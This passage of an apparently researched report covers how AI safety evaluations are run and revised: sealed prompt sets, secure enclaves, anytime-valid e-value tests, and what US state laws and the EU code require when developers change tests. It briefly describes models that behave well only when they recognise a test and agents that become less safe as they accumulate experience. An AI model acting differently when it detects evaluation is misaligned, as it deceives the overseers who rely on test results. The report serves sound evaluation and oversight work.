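Another option is to let the sealed set shrink. Before testing starts, the custodian splits the 1,000 prompts at random into five groups of 200. Round one uses all of them. After each failure, the custodian releases the transcripts for one group and retires it, so round two uses the remaining 800 prompts. Apart from the overall verdict, the developer learns nothing about the prompts still under seal. A clean result bounds the harm rate at 0.46%, 0.57%, 0.76%, 1.1% and 2.3% in rounds one to five. The developer gets 200 transcripts after each failure, as with fresh sets, but the bound is tighter than with fresh sets until round five.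 The custodian must choose the groups before seeing any results, because picking the 200 "most informative" transcripts afterwards would mean releasing the failures.

### Who holds the prompts

Testing a model through its developer's own service gives the developer a copy of every prompt. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), this is why OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" part of the ARC-AGI reasoning test and not on the part that the test's makers keep fully hidden. A developer can promise not to store the prompts, but the evaluator has to trust that promise.

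In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe a technical alternative that they tried on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They used a *secure enclave*, hardware that encrypts everything in its memory and issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running.

1. Google and the evaluator each check the fingerprint.
2. Google sends in the model and the evaluator sends in encrypted prompts.
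3. The model answers inside the enclave, where neither side can see the other's material.
4. The evaluator receives the answers, and the enclave shuts down.

The prompts came from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, which kept a reserve that no model had ever processed. Staff at AVERI, an institute that audits AI systems, decrypted the answers and scored them. Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing cost. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main expense.

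The pilot still required some trust in Google, which AVERI knowingly accepted. AVERI could not inspect all the software that ran, because removing Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering. Google's own services also signed and verified the fingerprint. An enclave can't stop a developer from learning about the tests through the results, so the custodian still has to limit what it reports.

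Handing the prompts to an outsider creates its own problems. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) warns that test makers may collude with model makers, and that AI tests lack the proctors and appeals that important human exams have. Sculley and colleagues point out that other researchers can't reproduce results from private prompts. They cite the FACTS Grounding benchmark, which publishes half of its items so that anyone can check whether a model does suspiciously better on the public half.

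Secrecy may also work better for some tests than others. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated developers competing on 13 benchmarks. Making every benchmark private reduced gaming on some but increased it on three others in all ten runs. The private versions weighted skills somewhat differently from the public ones, and when the weights were identical, the effect was no longer consistent. Because this is a simulation, I would read it only as a warning against hiding a test that measures something slightly different from what is publicly described.

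Most safety testing will stay inside companies for now, and medical regulators have rules for that situation. The FDA's 2022 guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in medical scans discourages reusing test cases, but sets conditions for manufacturers who do. They should draw each test at random from a pool that grows over time, use each case only a small, fixed number of times, and retire cases from outdated equipment. Only the assessment team may see the cases, and a log records each access. Manufacturers report results separately for reused and new cases.

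Suppose an AI developer keeps a pool of 5,000 prompts and draws 1,000 at random for each round. In round five, about 410 of the 1,000 will not have appeared in an earlier round. If the model does clearly worse on those than on the other 590, the developer has probably tuned it to the old prompts. This check is weak for rare harms, because at a 1% harm rate the 410 new prompts would produce only about four failures.

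### Rules and logs

A rule for revisions has to cover cases where a model fails and the team blames the test. Under the FDA's guidance on change plans for AI medical devices (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, reissued August 2025), the manufacturer records the failure and may test again only if an investigation traces the failure to something outside the plan.

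That exception is reasonable because equipment does break, but it also tempts people to find an outside cause every time. An evaluator can allow for one retest on fresh prompts by giving each test an error budget of 2.5% instead of 5%. With 1,000 prompts and no failures, this raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.30% to 0.37%, a small increase that avoids arguments about whether the excuse was good.

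No rule will cover faults that nobody foresaw, and for those the main protection is a change log. A useful entry gives the date, the change, the reason for it, what the people who made the change had already seen, and the score before and after on the same answers. If staff overruled a grader, the entry would also include the number of passes they had reread. The log should include runs that the developer never reported, as the FDA asks of manufacturers who reuse cases. Readers can then count the attempts before a pass.

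Two recent projects apply this to AI agents. *ClawProBench* (2026) froze 68 test scenarios with digital fingerprints. It also calls for permanent records of retired tasks and a label on every submitted result saying whether the system's makers had tuned it on the development tasks or seen the benchmark. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) ties each finding about a possible leak to one exact version of a benchmark and marks each route for a leak as open, partial, closed or unknown. The "unknown" option is valuable because a log that permits only "leaked" and "not leaked" will list many uncertain cases as "not leaked".

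Generating fresh prompts with a program can make them cheaper and easier to audit. In the *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), a public program creates new problems from known engineering problems by changing their numbers, using a secret random seed. Anyone can read the program's code without learning the next round's problems. This method suits calculations, but for harmful requests it would produce variations on templates. Those would count as fewer independent prompts than their total number, and a model may learn to recognise them.

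### Disputed answers

Some rescoring is unavoidable. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated attack tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, but most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that simple scorers of this kind catch about 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flag about 30% of harmless ones. If 1% of 10,000 answers are harmful, such a scorer flags 90 harmful answers and 2,970 harmless ones, so 97% of the answers it flags are harmless.

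In blind scoring, people with no stake in the launch judge a mixed, unlabelled set of answers, so that their wishes don't influence the correction. Checking the unflagged answers takes the most work. Suppose the grader flags 30 of 1,000 answers, and the readers also check 70 of the other 970. If they find nothing harmful among those 70, the grader could still have missed up to about 40 harmful answers, at 95% confidence. To bring the possible share of misses below 0.5%, they would have to read about 600 unflagged answers.

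Evaluators can instead allow for the grader's errors in the pass mark. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this with a large set of answers scored by an AI judge and a smaller set with reliable labels. But this correction can't make up for a very poor grader. With the scorer described above, raising the harm rate from 1% to 2% increases the share of flagged answers only from 30.6% to 31.2%.

### Evidence that an evaluator can check at any time

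The five-round plan fixes the number of prompts in advance, but an evaluator who uses an *e-value* can stop or continue at will. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains it as the winnings of someone who bets against the null in a game that is fair if the null is true, so large winnings are evidence that the null is false.

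To test the null hypothesis that the harm rate is at least 1%, a bettor starts with one pound and, before each prompt, stakes everything on a harmless answer. If the answer is harmless, the money is multiplied by 1/0.99. If it is harmful, the bettor loses everything. At a harm rate of exactly 1%, the expected multiplier for each bet is 0.99 × 1/0.99 + 0.01 × 0 = 1, so the game is fair. At any higher rate, the bettor loses on average.

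After *n* harmless answers in a row, the bettor has (1/0.99)ⁿ pounds, which passes 20 at the 299th answer. By Ville's inequality, if the null is true, the chance of ever reaching 20 pounds is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone looks. The evaluator can therefore stop and clear the model when the total reaches 20 pounds, with a false-clearance risk of at most 5%. A test with this property is *anytime-valid*. A fixed test also needs 299 prompts, so in this case the flexibility requires no extra prompts.

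The weakness is that one harmful answer ends the game. A more careful bettor can use the likelihood ratio between a harm rate of 0.2% and one of 1%. Each harmless answer then multiplies the money by 0.998/0.99, and each harmful one divides it by five. Reaching £20 takes 373 harmless answers if there are no harmful ones, and each harmful one adds about 200 to that number. An evaluator who saw one harmful answer in 299 prompts and then got 174 more harmless answers would have about £8.90. That isn't enough, but the evaluator can keep testing, and another 101 harmless answers would bring the total to £20.

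*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls this second kind of freedom *optional continuation*. In its example, a scientist plans 280 coin tosses, needs 154 heads to call the coin unfair, and gets fewer. With e-values, the scientist can toss again and multiply the new e-value by the old one. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) shows that tests based on e-values generally keep their error guarantee even if earlier results prompted the new test.

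The evaluator still has to choose each bet before seeing the answer, and a poor choice wastes data. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an anytime-valid bound on how often a model breaks a rule. The bound was designed to cover any failure rate and is very loose for rare failures. With it, showing that a harm rate is below 1% would take about 32,300 answers with no failures, compared with 299 for the simple bet.

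Even a well-designed e-value usually misses more real effects than a conventional schedule when the evaluator could have followed one. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) simulated drug trials with 20 planned looks at the data. The conventional schedule detected a real effect in 86.1% of trials, and e-values did so in 72.3%. When the analysts checked continuously, e-values detected the effect more often. For five rounds on agreed dates, I would use the conventional schedule and keep e-values for testing that has no timetable.

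### When the model has changed

Multiplying evidence across rounds answers a question that few people are asking, though it appeals to developers who have tested many versions. *E-values* (2019) describes the combined test as a test of a "global null", meaning that the null is true in every round. A large product doesn't show which model was safe, just as a small product of *p*-values from two stages of a trial doesn't show which stage had an effect.

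Suppose a model gives 250 harmless answers, for an e-value of 12.3. The developer retrains it, and the new version gives 50 harmless answers to fresh prompts, for an e-value of 1.65. The product, 20.4, is over the threshold, so the evaluator may conclude that at least one version has a harm rate below 1%. But the developer will release only the new version, and its 50 harmless answers rule out harm rates above about 5.8% but not lower ones.

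A new model therefore has to start again at 1. If the developer may try up to five versions, each has to reach 100 instead of 20, which takes 459 harmless answers with the simple bet. The product is useful if the model stays the same and the evaluator only adds prompts, or if the claim is about a series, such as whether a training method has ever produced a safe model.

Reusing prompts also limits how evaluators can combine e-values. *Differentially Private E-Values* (2025) explains that evaluators may multiply e-values from independent data but may only average them if the data overlap. E-values of 20 and 4 combine to 80 if they come from separate prompts, but to 12 if they come from the same ones. Averaging also requires each e-value to be valid by itself. If the developer built the second model after reading transcripts from the first round, the second model's e-value on those prompts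 is invalid, and no method of combining e-values can correct it.

Models that keep learning while in use are even harder to evaluate. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) considers a system whose training updates both its answers and the score it uses to decide which answers to release. According to the paper, running a sequential test on the released answers afterwards is invalid because the answers and the score change together. Each bet has to use only what was known before the update.

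### Early uses in AI testing

AI researchers have begun using these methods, mostly for purposes other than approving a model as safe. *E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential tests to the programs that check AI agents' work. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) applies them to leaderboards. In its simulation, six equally good models answered 2,000 questions while someone checked the ranking 200 times. Ordinary methods with a nominal 5% error rate declared a false difference in 30% to 51% of runs, compared with 1.6% for the anytime-valid test.

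In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) present a test that a regulator could use to check whether a model has changed since it was certified. The test gives the old and new versions the same prompts, scores their answers and uses a small neural network to bet on the difference in scores. To try it out, they trained the safety behaviour out of three models and saved ten versions of each. For Llama 3, the test caught even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and false alarms stayed below 5%.

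This test can't clear a model, because its null hypothesis is that the model has not changed. An evaluator can use it to decide when a certified model needs a full new test.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to clearing a system. The auditor looks for weak spots, choosing each case based on the system's earlier answers, and runs two tests in parallel. One tests the claim that the system does well enough on every sizeable group of cases, and the other tests the auditor's claim that the search will find a group on which it doesn't. Rejecting the auditor's claim means the system has passed this audit.

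They tried it on a program that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing, from clinical notes. The program agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall but only 58% in its worst category. The auditor wasn't given the categories, but it learned to concentrate on the weak ones. In simulations, an auditor told in advance where the fault was could prove it with 15 to 25 cases.

However, auditors with a poor search strategy often passed faulty systems. This doesn't violate the mathematical guarantee, which applies to the auditor's own strategy. A pass means that this auditor found nothing. It is evidence about the system as a whole only if the auditor would have found a fault had there been one. The hand-picked cases also can't be used to estimate an average harm rate, because the auditor chose them for being difficult.

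### What no calculation repairs

Every bound here applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. Suppose the test covers the kinds of request that make up 90% of real use, and a clean result shows a harm rate below 0.46% on those. If the model fails on everything else, its overall harm rate could be as high as 10.4%. Testing more prompts of the same kinds would lower the 0.46% bound but not the 10% that comes from untested kinds of request.

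The remedy is to collect better prompts. For medical scans, the FDA suggests taking consecutive cases from each hospital, so that nobody picks the ones the software handles well, and reporting the results separately from those for a set chosen to be difficult. An AI developer could likewise sample consecutive real requests, with users' privacy protected, and keep a separate set of attacks. Future attacks remain a problem, because nobody can sample requests that people haven't thought of yet.

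E-values also fail to detect a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. With the simple bet, its e-value reaches 20 after 299 prompts and a million after 1,375. Evaluators have to use other methods to look for differences between the model's behaviour in tests and in real use, such as making scenarios more realistic, examining the model's internal state and monitoring it after release.

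Some systems also change after they pass an evaluation. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, survey agents that store memories, skills and working rules for later use. Experience from harmless tasks has made some of these agents less safe, even when nobody retrained the underlying model. Chen and colleagues want evaluators to test such agents repeatedly as they accumulate experience, and to check that repaired faults don't return when the agents resume learning.

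## What laws, codes and reporting standards require when an evaluation changes

Few of the safeguards in the five-round plan are legal duties. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and the EU has a code of practice for them. These rules mostly require a company to publish a *safety framework*, its general plan for deciding which models are too dangerous and how to control them, and to report its test results. A company can fully meet both requirements without reporting how it changed the tests.

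### Moving the limit or removing questions

Suppose a company's framework treats a model as safe enough if it correctly answers fewer than 40% of 100 virology questions. A new model answers 44 correctly. The company could raise the limit to 45%, and the model would pass. Alternatively, its staff could decide that 12 of the questions test ordinary textbook knowledge and remove them. If the model answered 10 of those 12 correctly, its score would become 34 out of 88, or 38.6%, and it would pass under the old limit.

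Raising the limit changes the framework, so the company has to publish a justification. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same rule. Illinois's SB 315 does too, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under this rule, a company could raise its limit on the day it releases a model and give its reasons 30 days later.

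Removing the questions does not change the framework, so the company does not have to justify the removal. By the day of release, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the part outside evaluators played. That summary could give only the 38.6% figure. Neither the California law nor the New York law specifically requires the company to mention the 44% or the missing questions. The engrossed text of the Illinois bill, which predates the bill's final passage, does not specifically require it either.

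Whether a test revision counts as a change to the framework depends on how much detail the company put in the framework, so a company with a vague one has less to justify later. If the framework had listed the test's version and number of questions, removing 12 questions might well be a material change. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" its thresholds, while New York requires a detailed description of how it handles them.

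Both laws and the Illinois bill also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A regulator could argue that publishing the 38.6% figure without the 44% figure is misleading. But the ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, so it works better against deliberate concealment than against the honest self-deception Gelman and Loken describe.

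The laws also leave out most everyday harms. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so they would almost certainly not cover OpenAI's rereading of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers about self-harm.

### A record that New York no longer requires

New York nearly adopted a record-keeping rule that would have helped. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version that lawmakers passed in 2025 required large developers to record the specific tests and results behind each assessment in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Developers had to keep the record for as long as the model was in use plus five years.

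That would have let an investigator with the records for two successive models compare them and see which questions had disappeared, though it would not have required anyone to announce a change.

The governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the whole article before it took effect, and the new text has no such clause. But it lets the state office in charge of the law add reporting requirements, so New York could restore the duty without a new statute.

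### The European code

Companies may choose whether to sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), and those that do can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Enforcement starts on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

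A company that has signed must give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. The report must include all test results relevant to understanding the model's serious risks, how the company ran and scored the tests, and how scores compare across versions of the model. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The 44% seems to belong in such a report, but the company first decides what is relevant, and it might leave out a score that it blames on bad questions.

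The Code also requires a changelog for the framework and another for the model report, but none for individual tests. Each changelog must include a version number, a date and an account of how and why the document changed. If the company removes the virology questions after it has filed a report, the next version should explain the new result. If it removes them before filing the first report, the changelog will not show the removal, because there is no earlier version to compare.

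The AI Office might still find out that a company dropped a test its model failed, because it can ask for the company's records. The company has to keep detailed descriptions of its tests and results for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. It also has to keep track of key decisions in its risk assessment, and dropping such a test is arguably one of them. The public gets at most a summary of the report.

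The Code encourages revision in one respect. Tests must be at least state of the art, and a company must update its report if new developments seriously undermine a test's validity or if much better methods appear. A company that kept using a saturated test could therefore break its commitments. The Code also requires enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is, and fixing these can't cause a model to be wrongly cleared.

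A revised test could do more damage where the Code lets a company skip some requirements. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if the model scores no higher than an accepted older one on simple benchmarks and the company has no other reason to expect greater risk. The company then doesn't need outside evaluators or a public summary.

Suppose the older model correctly answered 39 of the 100 virology questions, including 6 of the 12 that the company later removed. Its score on the remaining 88 would be 37.5%.

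| | 100 questions | 88 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 39% | 37.5% |
| New model | 44% | 38.6% |

The new model is more capable on either version of the test, but comparing its new score of 38.6% with the older model's published 39% makes it look slightly less capable. The Code requires a safety margin for measurement error in these comparisons but doesn't expressly require a bridging run.

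The rules cover some uses of test items during development better than others. The Code lists keeping test data out of training as an example of good practice, but a company can fit a model to a test without training on it, for instance by choosing the snapshot with the best score. Evaluation teams receive test sets and past results where appropriate, so the people who adapt a test may know how earlier models did on it. However, a company must describe the limits of its safety measures, and the Code's example is that training on bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to detect. This requirement would cover a developer who trained a model on the prompts it had failed.

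External evaluations get stronger protection, because a developer may not store or analyse their inputs or outputs without the evaluators' express permission. If the developer obeys this rule, evaluators who refuse permission can keep a test set sealed even when the model runs on the developer's computers.

### Reporting standards and government guidance

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard that deals more directly with how companies describe their tests. It is a checklist for reports on tests of chemical and biological abilities, drawn up in consultation with 23 experts. McCaslin and colleagues criticize some developers for significantly modifying published benchmarks without clearly explaining the changes. One of their examples of a modified benchmark is ProtocolQA. When OpenAI used it to test o3, it replaced the multiple-choice format with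 open-ended questions to make the test harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but outsiders can follow them only if the developer documents them well.

The checklist covers the exact model version, the number of test items, the origin of the grading criteria and results under other testing conditions. It also covers which results would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, what would prove the developer's conclusions wrong, and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. A company that had registered a limit of 40% on all 100 virology questions could not easily report results for only the 88.

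None of the checklist's 28 questions is about what changed since the last report or which tests the developer dropped. The standard also covers only how well a developer reports a test, so a clear report of a poor test can meet it.

Government guidance is voluntary too. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST invited comments until March 31, 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft guide it wants evaluators to adopt voluntarily. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, does not cover how evaluators build their own tests, how they interpret results, or how they test whether models refuse harmful requests. Most revisions that could lead evaluators to clear an unsafe model fall into one of those areas.

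NIST may do more through its own testing. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme that tests models on data withheld from their developers, starting with models that handle both images and text.

| | Model versions | Dropped or altered tests | Test items used in development | Outside access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Compare scores across versions | Report all relevant results; no log for each test | Keeping test data out of training is an example of good practice | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; AI Office sees the report |
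| California | New report for a new or substantially modified model | No specific duty | No specific duty | State how far outsiders took part |
| New York | Same as California | No specific duty, but the state office may add one | No specific duty | Same as California |
| Illinois (engrossed bill) | Same as California | No specific duty | No specific duty | Same as California, plus a yearly audit |
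| STREAM checklist | Give the exact version tested | No question about changes between reports | No question about it | Third party may vouch for withheld details |

### What companies have promised

McCaslin and colleagues also quote promises from two companies' 2025 policies. OpenAI said it would publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations, its reasons for releasing a model and any other decisive context. Anthropic said it would release key information about evaluation and deployment, leaving out sensitive details. Neither passage mentions changes to tests, but OpenAI's would cover a revision that decided whether a model could be released.

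A firmer promise would have legal force. California and New York require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and New York can fine them up to $1 million for a first breach and $3 million for later ones. If a company's framework promised to publish both scores whenever it revised a test, the state could fine the company for failing to do so, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to leave the promise out.

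Minimum standards would remove that incentive. A New York State Senate bill would require the state to adopt minimum standards for company frameworks by July 2028. These could include a rule on revised tests, though the bill's opening lines mention only preventing unreasonable risk. In another bill, the same senator has proposed that outside verifiers check whether developers follow their frameworks.

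### Secrecy, speed and cost

Some questions in a biology test might help someone build a weapon, so developers have a good reason not to publish everything about it. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave out such details, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. For a revised test, the independent body would need to see both versions and both scores. Much of the information isn't dangerous. Without publishing any questions, a company can report that it removed 12 of 100 and that the score fell from 44% to 38.6%.

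In Illinois, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* allows the auditor to see unredacted material, though the company may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings.

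Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the auditor's task as checking compliance with the law's framework requirements. So an auditor who saw both virology scores would have little ground to object unless the framework had a rule about removing questions.

A harder objection is that explaining every change takes too long. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that developers prepare their reports on aggressive commercial schedules, and a company that adjusts its prompts every week can't write a detailed explanation each time. McCaslin and colleagues reply that a common standard saves time because staff no longer have to work out what to report, and that time pressure makes mistakes more likely. The EU's code lets a company acting in good faith file an interim report and send the full one up to 15 business days later. For minor changes, an automatic record of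 the test files would usually be enough, and a company could write explanations only for changes that turn a fail into a pass.

Outside audits cost more than record-keeping and need people who understand the tests. In Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, Didech, a sponsor of the Illinois bill, says small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. Concerns from Anthropic and others led to amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of proprietary information. The $500 million revenue threshold spares small companies the expense, and the EU lets smaller firms give less detail. Auditing revisions should add little cost for large companies that already keep both versions of each test and the model's answers, because the auditor can rescore the old answers without running the model again.
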